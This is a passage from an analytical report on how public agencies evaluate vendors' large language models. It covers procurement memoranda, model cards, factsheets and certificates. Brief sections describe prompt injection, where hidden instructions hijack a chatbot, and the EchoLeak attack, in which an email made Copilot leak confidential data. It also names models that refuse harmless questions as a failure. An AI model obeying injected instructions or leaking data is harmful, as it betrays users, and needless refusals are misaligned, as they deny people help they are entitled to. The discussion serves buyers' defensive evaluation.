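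For the benefits chatbot, the optional items are the more useful ones. A score on ambiguous questions would give some idea of how the model handles a caller who leaves out their household size. A feature that cites the manual would let a caseworker check an answer in seconds. Vought suggests that agencies may want the extra documents for public-facing LLMs. Agencies can also use the disclosures to compare offers more broadly, but only if the solicitation includes criteria for that comparison.

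Agencies "should avoid" requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, but only "where practicable". An agency with a strong reason could still ask for the weights, though it would learn little from them about a chatbot's answers.

The memorandum covers every LLM an agency buys, including those built into other software. It exempts national security systems and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Agencies that use a model under a free, open-source license don't have to apply the requirements, but they should check the model against the principles before using it. All agencies covered by the memorandum had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

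Agencies should also label the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. This formally makes truthfulness a risk limit, but every LLM sometimes states falsehoods, so a literal reading would exclude them all. M-26-04 sets no maximum number of false answers and doesn't specify who should count them. Models A, B and C from the benefits example have very different error rates, but all three vendors could supply the four required items and promise to comply.

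### Relying on the vendor's own evidence

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, thinks the memorandum trusts vendors too much. Hickok's main complaint in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) is that vendors evaluate their own models. They use standard tests that the AI industry often designed, can tune their models to do well on them, and report the scores to agencies that have no independent way to check them. Hickok had interviewed more than 20 public procurement professionals, who agreed that AI evaluations should be independent and that risks should be disclosed before purchase.

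The rule doesn't set a level of detail for the cards, so a vendor can satisfy it with a page of generalities, and two vendors' cards may differ too much for an agency to compare. M-26-04 also doesn't require vendors to disclose where their training data came from. Hickok cites xAI's card for Grok 4.1, which did not contain the word "bias," as an example of a thin card.

Existing contracts are another gap, because agencies need to amend them only "to the extent practicable". Agencies should make the amendment before they use an option to extend a contract. A long contract signed just before the memorandum could therefore outlast it without ever including the new terms. Most of the large developers already had federal contracts when the memorandum came out. xAI's ran for 18 months from September 2025.

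Some of the criticism is too strong. M-26-04 supplements M-25-22 without replacing it, so an agency that buys an LLM still has to test proposals as far as practicable, even though, as Hickok notes, the later memorandum leaves out the independent evaluation found in the earlier one. Agencies' updated policies must also give their own staff a way to report violations. This partly answers Hickok's objection that complaints about bad answers go to the vendor, which has a conflict of interest. But members of the public, who would use a benefits chatbot, have no such guarantee.

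The memorandum gives part of a reasonable case for relying on vendors. Agencies often buy LLMs through resellers and software makers, who can pass on only what the developer is willing to share. Strict demands for documents could exclude those sellers without making any model safer. Some facts, such as what a developer did in training to reduce false answers, can only come from the developer. Having one developer write a document also takes less work than having a hundred agencies investigate the same model separately. And because the requirements are material to payment, a vendor that knowingly lies about compliance takes a legal risk.

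These arguments are stronger for facts about how a model was made than for claims about how well it performs. An agency can't practically reconstruct a model's training, but it can ask the model questions about food benefits and grade the answers. The threat of legal action also does little to prevent vague claims. A card that reports "strong performance on factual benchmarks" may be true, but the benefits office can't learn from it how well the model answers questions about cash gifts.

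### How agencies had applied the rules by late 2026

M-26-04 left agencies to write their own policies, which vary a good deal. One of the earliest, the Interior Department's *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McInerny and Brandon, 2026), requires LLM vendors to supply enough information to show compliance with the two principles. OMB wrote that agencies "must" test proposals as far as practicable, but Interior wrote that evaluators "should" test them to the maximum extent feasible. The policy also encourages buying teams to measure how much faster purchases become and to reward "responsible risk acceptance" that speeds up a project, for instance with bonuses, but it has no matching reward for an official who stops a purchase after finding a serious fault in the product.

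The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026) requires an impact assessment before most solicitations, which rates the purchase as low, moderate or high impact. Before awarding a high-impact contract, the department needs the chief AI officer's written agreement, a legal review and approval from the cybersecurity staff. Solicitations should include "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds", a plan for bias testing and a description of where the data came from.

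The thresholds are the closest thing to a risk limit in any of these agency policies, but the letter doesn't specify a figure, method or sample size. A contracting officer could comply by requiring 99.9% accuracy on eligibility questions or 80% on a general trivia test.

Under the Energy Department's standard contract clause, the vendor does most of the testing. It must test for bias with government-approved sets of questions, including "prompt pairs" where feasible. A prompt pair is two questions that differ in only one respect, such as the political party they mention, so a tester can see whether the tone or substance of the answers changes. The vendor must also recheck compliance every year and give the government a summary on request. It warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers, and it must document known weaknesses. If the government reports repeated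 or systemic errors, the vendor must make reasonable corrections at no extra cost. But the clause sets no minimum accuracy, so a vendor could meet all these terms and still deliver a chatbot that is often wrong about SNAP until the government reports the errors.

The Energy Department's policy is also narrower than OMB's in that it applies only when AI is a "predominant function" of the purchase, whereas M-26-04 covers LLMs that come inside other software. The department's policy leaves out its management and operating contracts for now because the rules are hard to apply to research.

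In May 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) posted five standard clauses for AI purchases above the government's "micro-purchase" threshold (HUD, 2026). One requires contractors to disclose their use of AI, the model's characteristics, the sources of its training data and any features that explain its output. This fills one of the gaps Hickok found in M-26-04. Others cover continuous testing and high-impact uses. HUD also has security terms that require contractors to carry out AI risk assessments, a "bias and fairness evaluation" and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. A cheap chatbot subscription could fall below the threshold, in which case the clauses wouldn't apply.

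The Pentagon issued its guidance on October 20, 2026, seven months after the deadline for updating policies. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the guidance consists largely of templates. The office that needs the AI uses one to choose which documents vendors must supply, and two others contain wording for solicitations and contracts. Compliance with the principles is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the language to the risk of the purchase. By contrast, Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA's contract clause from the same month mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and asks vendors for "reasonable efforts" toward factual answers.

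A vendor selling the same model to all five agencies could face five different requests. It would have to reveal its data sources to HUD, help the Energy Department meet an accuracy threshold that the department chose, and give the Pentagon whatever the particular office had selected. None of the five policies sets a maximum rate of wrong answers. Officials do set numbers for more familiar risks. For example, the Interior Department gives vendors 30 days to fix critical security flaws.

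### What European developers must pass on

The EU's AI Act places its main duty on the developer rather than the buyer. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model (the Act's term for most foundation models) must give documentation to firms that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give these firms a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and help them meet their own obligations.

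An annex to the Act sets the minimum, which includes the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the release date, the architecture and number of parameters, the license, the kinds and maximum size of input, and the type and origin of the training data. This is more specific than M-26-04, which calls for a card but doesn't specify its contents. The annex doesn't list evaluation results, which a developer must record in a separate technical file that regulators, but not customers, can request.

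The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Models released under a free and open license, with public weights, are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a standard way to comply. Its Model Documentation Form marks who may see each item: the EU's AI Office, national authorities or the firms that build on the model. A buyer comparing two signatories can at least expect both to answer the same questions in the same order, which isn't true of American cards.

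Article 53 helps only some buyers. Suppose a city in the Netherlands wants a benefits chatbot. If it builds one from a model, it is a provider under the Act and can claim the documentation. If it buys a finished chatbot from a software maker, only the software maker can claim the documentation, and the city has to get the information through its contract.

The EU model contractual clauses for public purchases of AI are meant partly for that situation. A group of procurement specialists drafted them with the Commission's support and updated them in March 2025. They come in a full version for systems that the Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for the rest. The full version commits the supplier to risk management, control of data quality, technical documentation, logs, human oversight and cybersecurity. The buyer and supplier use an annex to set the required accuracy and how to measure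 it. The benefits office's cap would fit well there, but the clauses are voluntary and the annex leaves the number blank.

### Public records in Britain and risk sheets in Japan

The British government's most distinctive requirement is that central departments publish a record of certain algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The standard covers tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting the public. A benefits chatbot would qualify because it interacts with the public, even if it never influenced a claim, so the British rule avoids the doubt over the term "high-impact" in M-25-21.

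A full British record describes how the tool works, who supplied it, what data and model it uses, what risks the department found, and how it deals with them. American agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but Hickok found that the public knew little about the LLMs in them beyond their names. A British department considering the same product as an earlier buyer can also read what that buyer found, provided the record was kept up to date.

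In May 2025, Japan's Digital Agency issued a guideline on how ministries buy and use generative AI, with one checklist for choosing a supplier and another for the contract. Staff also fill in a sheet to judge whether a project is high-risk, based on who will use the system, what kind of work it does, whether it handles confidential or personal data, and whether an official checks its output before anyone relies on it. A benefits chatbot would raise concerns on several of these points because the public uses it directly and no official sees the answers first. In M-25-21, by contrast, human oversight doesn't affect the classification.

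### Banks and hospitals

Regulated companies have faced similar questions for longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two of the main US bank supervisors, issued guidance on "model risk", the chance of loss from wrong or misused models. It dealt mostly with the statistical models banks use for lending and trading, including models bought from outside. A bank was supposed to get evidence from the vendor on how the model was developed and tested and where it shouldn't be used. The bank was then supposed to validate the model for its own customers and products, monitor the results, and plan for the vendor withdrawing it.

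The guidance recognized that vendors might keep their methods secret. A bank that couldn't inspect a model was to rely more on testing it, by varying the inputs and comparing its output with real outcomes or other models. The guidance also described checking forecasts against statistical ranges. This comes closer to a statistical comparison than OMB's memoranda do, but it was meant for validating a model that a bank was using, not for ranking competing offers.

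In April 2026 the supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text that excludes generative AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. A bank that buys a chatbot still has to manage the risk of depending on an outside supplier, under separate guidance from 2023. But such purchases are becoming common, and banks no longer have supervisory guidance on validating generative models.

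American health rules required the most documentation. Under a federal rule that took effect in stages from 2024, makers of certified electronic health record software had to give hospitals information on the predictive tools they supplied with it. The 31 required items included the intended use, the training data, how the maker tested the tool on outside data, and measures of accuracy and fairness. Hospitals could therefore see actual performance figures, which M-26-04 makes optional and Article 53 doesn't require providers to give customers. The rule applied to the makers of the record software, so it didn't cover a chatbot that a hospital bought separately. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these requirements to reduce the burden on developers.

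### Where the rules leave the number to the buyer

| Type of evidence | Texts that ask for it |
|---|---|
| Developer's documents | M-26-04 for every LLM; the AI Act for firms that build on a model; the EU clauses; the 2011 bank guidance; the US health rule |
| Developer's or vendor's test results | M-26-04, if the agency requests them; the 2011 bank guidance; the US health rule |
| Buyer's own test | M-25-22 before the award, as far as practicable; M-25-21 before a high-impact use begins; the 2011 bank guidance |
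| Review by someone outside the project | M-25-21 for high-impact uses, by a colleague in the agency; the 2011 bank guidance |
| Public record | M-25-21, as an inventory; the British standard, in more detail |
| Numerical limit on errors or harm | None. The Energy Department's letter and the EU clauses expect the buyer to supply a figure |
| Statistical comparison of competing models | None. M-25-21 compares AI with the agency's existing process, and the 2011 bank guidance compares models to validate them |

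The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. This threshold, the best-known number in the Act, measures the size of the training run, not how often the finished model gives a harmful answer.

Regulators have good reason not to set one error limit for everything. A rate that is tolerable in a tool that drafts meeting notes would be unacceptable in one that advises on benefits or drug doses, and no central office knows every use. But regulators could still have required each buyer to state its own limit, the number of answers it will grade, and how sure it must be that a model meets the limit. An agency buying the benefits chatbot can write "no more than 10 harmful errors per 10,000 answers" into its solicitation under any of these rules, but it has to work out for itself whether 500 graded answers are enough to tell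 model B from model A.

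## What vendors' model cards and factsheets tell a buyer

The benefits office can expect a model card or system card from the developer and a factsheet from the vendor of the finished chatbot. The factsheet contains the vendor's written answers to a buyer's standard questions. M-26-04 requires cards in federal purchases, and a state office would probably ask for them too. The office wants to know whether these documents could show that a chatbot makes at most 10 harmful errors in 10,000 answers.

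### From a short label to 300 pages

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in a 2018 preprint and presented it at a conference in 2019. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) says model cards were based on the nutrition labels on food and the datasheets that come with electronic parts. A card was supposed to be short and readable, and to explain what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. In 2019, IBM researchers published a proposal for factsheets, which they based on the declarations suppliers sign to confirm that a product conforms to a standard.

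Hugging Face adopted the model card early. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes how the site displays each model's README file under the heading "Model Card". Almost any text a developer uploads therefore counts as a card. In October 2022 the average card on the site had 191 words, and the cards of the 100 most downloaded models averaged 521.

The leading developers' documents have become much longer. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, reports that the card is 319 pages long. The September card for the next version had more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

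*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalizing the idea of a system card. Meta argued that a document about the model alone leaves too much out, because risk arises in the whole chain of data, model and product. It wrote 22 cards for general readers about the systems behind Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for the long reports that come with their new models. Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products, and Google mostly publishes model cards. A buyer considering bids based on three developers' models could receive three documents that share few headings. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work at the software company Red Hat, expect these differences to confuse organizations comparing products.

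The name "system card" can also mislead a buyer, because the system it refers to is the developer's model with the developer's own safeguards. The benefits office is buying a different system, with its own instructions, filters and policy manual.

### Reading one card for a benefits chatbot

Suppose a vendor offers the office a chatbot built on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organizations must apply for Mythos. One system card covers both. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's review, goes through the card in order and gives its section numbers.

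| Section of the card | Subject | Use to the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summary of the model's training | Background |
| 2 | Catastrophic risks, including biological weapons and dangerous autonomy, with a report from the outside evaluator METR | Almost none |
| 3 | Cyberattacks | Almost none |
| 4 | Safeguards and harmlessness | Some, because the public can type anything into the chat window |
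| 5 | Safety when the model acts as an agent, including influence campaigns and prompt injection | High for prompt injection if the chatbot reads uploaded letters, otherwise low |

Sections 2 and 3 cover catastrophic misuse and loss of control. They matter a great deal to governments and to Anthropic, which has to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, but a caseworker could skip both without missing anything about food benefits. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that companies should work out whom a disclosure is for and which decisions it could inform. Much of this card is for people who worry about misuse, whereas a benefits office is mostly worried about how the model will behave in ordinary use.

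Section 4 is more useful because it covers two kinds of failure, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The second may be more common at a benefits office. Someone might ask whether an old drug conviction affects their food benefits, and an overcautious model might refuse because the question mentions drugs. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's summary of another current card, also addresses both failures. It reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. That is good news for an existing OpenAI customer, but an office choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic can't tell from it which developer's model refuses fewer harmless requests.

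Section 5.2 covers prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack the model. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 for the same problem. If applicants can upload letters, the office should read this section closely and ask the vendor whether its product has the same defenses as the setup Anthropic tested.

The office most needs to know how often its chatbot, using the state's manual, would give an answer that causes someone to lose a benefit. The card for a general model doesn't include that figure, and no developer could have supplied it. Anthropic's launch announcement describes how the new models helped with software migrations and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, but those results don't show whether the chatbot would correctly count a cash gift as income.

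The developer leaves some gaps by choice. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the June models, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. The office can manage without the first two. The training data would be more useful, since it might show whether the model was trained on old SNAP rules that it could repeat as current.

A model that shows no failures in a vendor's tests may still fail in a buyer's own use. In the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added the warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". That warning applies to a chat service that answers questions about household size and medical deductions.

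Cards also change after publication. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and two days later it corrected figures in three sections where "Mythos" labels should have read "Fable". A buyer who read the first version could have mistaken the public model's results for the restricted model's. An office that relies on a card should save a dated copy and note which model each figure describes.

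### What vendors wrote in 39 factsheets

A factsheet should be closer to what the office needs, because it covers the finished product and the buyer's side writes the questions. The most widely used one in American local government is the AI FactSheet from the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local agencies that formed in 2023 and now has more than 600 public members. More than 300 public bodies and hundreds of vendors have used it. The coalition keeps completed factsheets in a searchable registry, but its reviewers mainly check that vendors have filled in every field, not that the answers are accurate.

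In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined what vendors write in the FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended questions. They collected the 39 completed FactSheets that the coalition had received by October 2025. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total. Two of the researchers scored the answers separately and then settled their disagreements. Their rubric, from an advocacy group called the Center for Democracy & Technology, gives 1 point for little or no relevant information, 2 for partial information and 3 for specific information.

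Vendors did best at explaining what their product is for and where it shouldn't be used, with 16 of the 39 scoring 3. On training data, 22 scored 1 and 10 scored 2. A typical low-scoring answer was that the data had been "collected with proprietary methods". One maker of a chatbot for residents scored 2 for explaining that it trained the chatbot on information its government customers had already published on their websites, which at least identifies the kind of data.

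The answers on performance were worse. The form includes questions about how vendors measure performance and what level they have reached, but 21 of the 39 reported no results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. None of the 39 scored 3. Vendors that gave figures often described their test data only as "internal" or "proprietary", and none of the reported evaluations used a public dataset. An outsider therefore couldn't repeat any of the tests or compare two products on the same questions.

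One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which means 1,000 wrong answers in 10,000. The benefits office's cap is 10 harmful errors, so no more than 1% of those wrong answers could be harmful, and the office can't tell from the factsheet whether the model meets that limit. Even a very high accuracy percentage may be too coarse. If harmful errors were the only errors that models A, B and C made, their accuracy would be 99.70%, 99.92% and 99.97%. All three vendors could truthfully report 100% by rounding to the nearest whole number, even though model A makes three times as many harmful errors as the cap allows.

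Kuehnert and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. The vendors and agencies had chosen to join a coalition devoted to disclosure, so they were probably more willing than most to share information. The products included other kinds of AI, such as software that detects objects in city streets, so the counts don't describe foundation models alone. The scores also depend on judgment about what counts as specific, though this hardly affects the finding that more than half the vendors gave no performance results.

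### Three purposes for one form

The interviews help explain the blank fields. People wanted the FactSheet to serve three purposes, and an answer that suits one may be useless for another.

Many vendors used the factsheet to advertise. The registry is public, so a factsheet may be the first thing a customer sees of a small company, and one vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. When asked about performance, a vendor reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which measures how much time the product saves but not how often it is wrong. Some buyers were content with this kind of information. A finance specialist in a small city didn't care how the programming worked, only how the product solved the problem.

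Other agency staff and most vendors wanted the form to help agencies judge whether a product was good enough for its intended use and whether its risks were acceptable. That judgment required test results and information about where the data came from, which vendors seldom supplied. Agencies often relied on general security certificates instead, though these don't cover a model's behavior.

Both groups also saw the form as a way to build a working relationship. A city privacy specialist said that one vendor's answer "wasn't perfect" but that the vendor had tried, because it felt safe with the agency and knew the questions weren't a trap.

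Vendors had practical reasons to withhold information. Public records laws may let competitors obtain whatever a company writes to a city. One vendor told the researchers, "Everything's FOIAed," referring to the federal Freedom of Information Act. Another would not reveal its methods because "that's our edge". Many vendors also couldn't describe the training data, because they had built their products on GPT-4 or another developer's model and knew no more about its data than the city did. Several suggested adding a list of common foundation models to the form for vendors to choose from, which would at least let a buyer know which developer's model card to read.

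Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as an evaluation. They advise the coalition not to base a quality certificate on it alone, and cities to ask follow-up questions when answers are weak. They also recommend that governments share their experiences of products with each other and combine documents with pilots, audits and tests.

The benefits office could start with the claim of 90% accuracy. Staff could ask how many questions the vendor used, who wrote them, who graded the answers, which version of the product the vendor tested, and how many of the wrong answers could have led someone to lose a benefit. A vendor that has done serious testing can answer in an afternoon. A failure to answer is also informative, although the vendor may only be a small firm that never ran the test.

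This advice is hardest to follow for buyers with the least expertise, because someone has to know which follow-up questions to ask and recognize an evasive reply. In a formal competition, the office also has to treat bidders equally, so an informal exchange with one vendor can become a legal problem. Sending the same written follow-up questions to every shortlisted vendor avoids that problem, but it also removes some of the informality that made vendors candid.

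### When a claim of safety separates vendors

Economists have a general explanation for why such documents disappoint. In 1970 George Akerlof described a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones and so won't pay extra for good ones, which leads their owners to withdraw them from sale. Similarly, if an office can't tell a model that makes 3 harmful errors per 10,000 answers from one that makes 30, a vendor can't charge more to recover what it spends on reducing errors. In 1973 Michael Spence proposed an answer, the signal, which is an action that is worthwhile for better sellers but not for worse ones. In his example, a degree can identify able workers because they find it easier to earn.

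*Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* treats model cards as signals from sellers. But a disclosure separates safe vendors from unsafe ones only if it is hard to fake or somebody checks it. If a claim is equally hard for every vendor to make, either all of them can make it or none can.

The condition for checking can be written out. Let V be what a vendor gains if the office believes its product is safe, c the cost of writing the document, q the probability that the office discovers a false claim, and F the penalty for a false claim beyond losing V. A vendor with an unsafe product who claims that it is safe can then expect to gain

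(1 − q)V − qF − c.

A false claim is unprofitable when q is greater than (V − c)/(V + F). Suppose V is $200,000 and c is close to zero. If a vendor caught lying loses only the contract, F is zero and the office would have to catch nearly every false claim to deter it. A penalty of $300,000 lowers the required share to 40%, and a penalty of $1.8 million lowers it to 10%. F is larger for a vendor that expects to sell to neighboring states than for one making a single sale, because those states would hear about the false claim.

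A basic model card takes too little work to show that a developer was careful. In the Hugging Face study, an employee of the site wrote detailed cards for models that other people had built. The cards averaged almost 600 words, and each took about 40 minutes. A 300-page system card costs far more to produce, but the expense mainly shows that the developer can afford to run many tests, which is also true of a wealthy developer with a careless product.

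Individual claims vary more than whole documents. The first three in this table come from completed FactSheets.

| Claim | What stops a vendor from faking it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The design lets customers use AI "safely, responsibly, and ethically" | Nothing | Nobody, since no test result could contradict it |
| The model trained on "diverse, open-source datasets" | Very little | The developer |
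| 90% accuracy in internal tests | Little, unless a contract attaches a penalty | The vendor, or a buyer who gets the questions and answers |
| A score on a public test | The risk that someone repeats the test | Anyone with access to the model |
| A specific weakness | Admitting it may lose sales, so few vendors would invent one | The buyer, by trying it |

Weaknesses that vendors admit are unusually credible because vendors have little reason to invent them. One vendor of an internal chatbot reported 79.5% on its own measure of whether answers were correct and to the point, against a target of 90%. The disclosure scored only 2 on the rubric because the vendor didn't explain its method, but a company inventing a number would probably have chosen a higher one.

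If a model trained on the questions in a public test, a buyer who repeats the test can get the same high score and miss the problem. The developer would have to disclose how much its training data overlaps with the test, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it scored does this adequately.

In the FactSheets, 21 of 39 vendors said nothing about performance, even though their customers read the registry. There is a respectable argument that the market should prevent this. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if sellers can easily prove their claims, buyers should treat silence as bad news. The best seller then discloses, the next best has to do so or be taken for average, and so on down to the worst. Some of the silent vendors probably had no results to report. Others may have learned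 that buyers don't hold a blank field against them. Disclosure is also risky for vendors that fear competitors, especially those with the most to show, because a detailed account of good methods gives rivals something to copy, while "high accuracy" gives away nothing.

A buyer can change some of this. If the benefits office announces that it will score a missing test result as a failure, vendors have less reason to withhold results. If it asks for the graded questions along with the percentage, q rises.

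### Whether cards affect which models people pick

A signal also has to influence the people who choose models. The best evidence comes from Liang and colleagues, who studied all 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of October 1, 2022. Of these, 32,111 (43%) had a model card, and those models received 90.5% of all downloads. That doesn't show that cards attract users, because developers of popular models have more reason to write cards, and better-funded teams tend to produce both good models and good documents.

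The cards also often lacked the sections a cautious buyer would read first. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, the shares for limitations and evaluation rose to 39% and 47%. Liang and colleagues add that the evaluation sections tended to give one overall score for a whole test set, which can hide errors that affect particular groups. Model C would look fine on such a card, even though all of its harmful errors concern eligibility. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a newer check of 100 Hugging Face cards, found performance measures in more than 90 of them, but roughly 40 didn't name any uses to avoid. It used a much smaller sample and a different method, so comparing the two studies can't show how much cards have improved.

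Liang and colleagues ran a trial to find out whether model cards increase downloads. They added detailed cards to 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. They measured the change in average weekly downloads from the three weeks before to the three weeks after, then subtracted the change for 92 similar models that they left alone. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all the models at the time.

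The results differed between the two batches. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison models, so the cards had no visible effect. In the second batch of 16 models, uploaded a week later, downloads rose 29.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.6% to 47.5%, and the comparison models showed no significant change. The small number of models is a likelier explanation for the difference than the Thanksgiving holiday, which Liang and colleagues suggest may have hidden an effect in the first batch. Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models' downloads covered the same holiday. The trial is some evidence that cards can raise downloads, but the average effect could be anywhere from negligible to large.

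Downloading a model is also very different from buying one. Downloads are free and require no commitment, and one engineer's automated script can account for hundreds of them. People may have downloaded the newly documented models because the card explained how to run them, not because of anything it said about risk. The trial didn't compare cards that report serious weaknesses with cards that report none, so it can't show whether people avoid a model after reading about its faults. It also didn't involve procurement officers, budgets or contracts. An agency can require a card from every bidder and score the proposals without anyone reading more than the card's summary.

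### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Developers that depend on business customers disclose more than the rest, which is consistent with buyers rewarding openness. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023, scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs, and all three sell mainly to businesses. xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that the large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one.

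This pattern fits the idea that business customers get answers because they ask for them, but the evidence is weak because the index includes only four such companies. The score also depends on how much effort a company puts into reporting. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index did considerably better than those whose information the researchers had to gather.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives developers an average score of about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37. The average fell partly because the researchers replaced many questions and raised the standard for others, but developers also became less cooperative. Of the companies contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Some companies also stopped publishing facts they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer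 gave the computing power and energy it used for training.

The index measures how much developers disclose, not how safe their models are. A developer could earn points for publishing a terrible test result, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean that its models make fewer harmful errors than Anthropic's. Developers that offer downloadable weights can still score low, as DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26) did.

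Buyers can still use the index to decide which questions are worth asking. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. A reseller of a Google or OpenAI model probably can't supply those facts, but it can give the benefits office the chatbot's answers to 500 of the office's own questions.

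## Independent tests, audits and certificates

Outsiders can supply some of the evidence that a factsheet leaves out. An independent test is designed and run by someone other than the developer, vendor or buyer. A certificate is an outside body's statement that an organization or product meets a published standard. Buyers can easily mistake evidence about a company for evidence about its chatbot.

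| Evidence | What the assessor examines | Who usually pays | Use for judging answers about food benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Whether a company's security controls work | The vendor | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How a company manages its AI | The vendor | Indirect, since it covers the process for finding errors |
| Benchmark or red-team test | How a model or product responds to chosen inputs | A nonprofit, a government or the vendor | Some, if the inputs resemble the office's questions |
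| Audit of a developer | Whether its safety claims are true and its practices sound | The developer | Little, unless the audit covers ordinary errors |

### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 attest

SOC 2 is a reporting framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Under it, an accounting firm examines a company's controls, such as encrypting data and closing the accounts of people who leave. The report must cover security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

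"Processing integrity" concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately enough to meet the vendor's own commitments. It doesn't limit how often a model can give wrong answers unless the vendor has promised an error rate.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. A certified company has an AI policy, named people responsible for it, and procedures for assessing risks, monitoring systems and correcting faults. An outside body audits these arrangements, normally issues a certificate for three years, and checks them again every year. The company decides which products the certificate covers and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. If the maker of model A had assessed its rate of harmful errors and recorded why that rate was tolerable, it could therefore hold the same certificate as the maker of model C, even though A makes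 ten times as many harmful errors as C.

When New York City's chatbot gave business owners unlawful advice, it was running on Microsoft's cloud, which accounting firms had covered in SOC 2 reports for years. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, also had SOC 2 reports, and Microsoft announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in March 2025. That June, the security firm Aim Security described a flaw, EchoLeak, that let an attacker's email make Copilot leak confidential data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers, but this kind of attack would worry a benefits office whose chatbot reads uploaded letters.

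The office should still ask for both a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The SOC 2 report helps it judge whether a vendor's former employee could still open applicants' conversations, which testing the chatbot's answers would not reveal. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate makes it more likely that someone at the vendor is responsible for responding when caseworkers report errors. The office should check that each document's stated scope includes the chatbot, and read the exceptions that the accountants listed.

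Some certificates rate models rather than a company's management. The "Safe AI Certificate" in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026) ranks 17 models on human rights, support for democracy, historical accuracy and avoidance of harmful actions. EuroSafeAI marks the scores as preliminary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the top grade, an A, but the grade doesn't measure how well the model would handle medical deductions for a benefits office.

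### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit whose members include many AI companies. It simulates a "naive or moderately knowledgeable user with malicious or vulnerable intent", according to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. The test prompts fall into 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, hate, privacy and unqualified professional advice.

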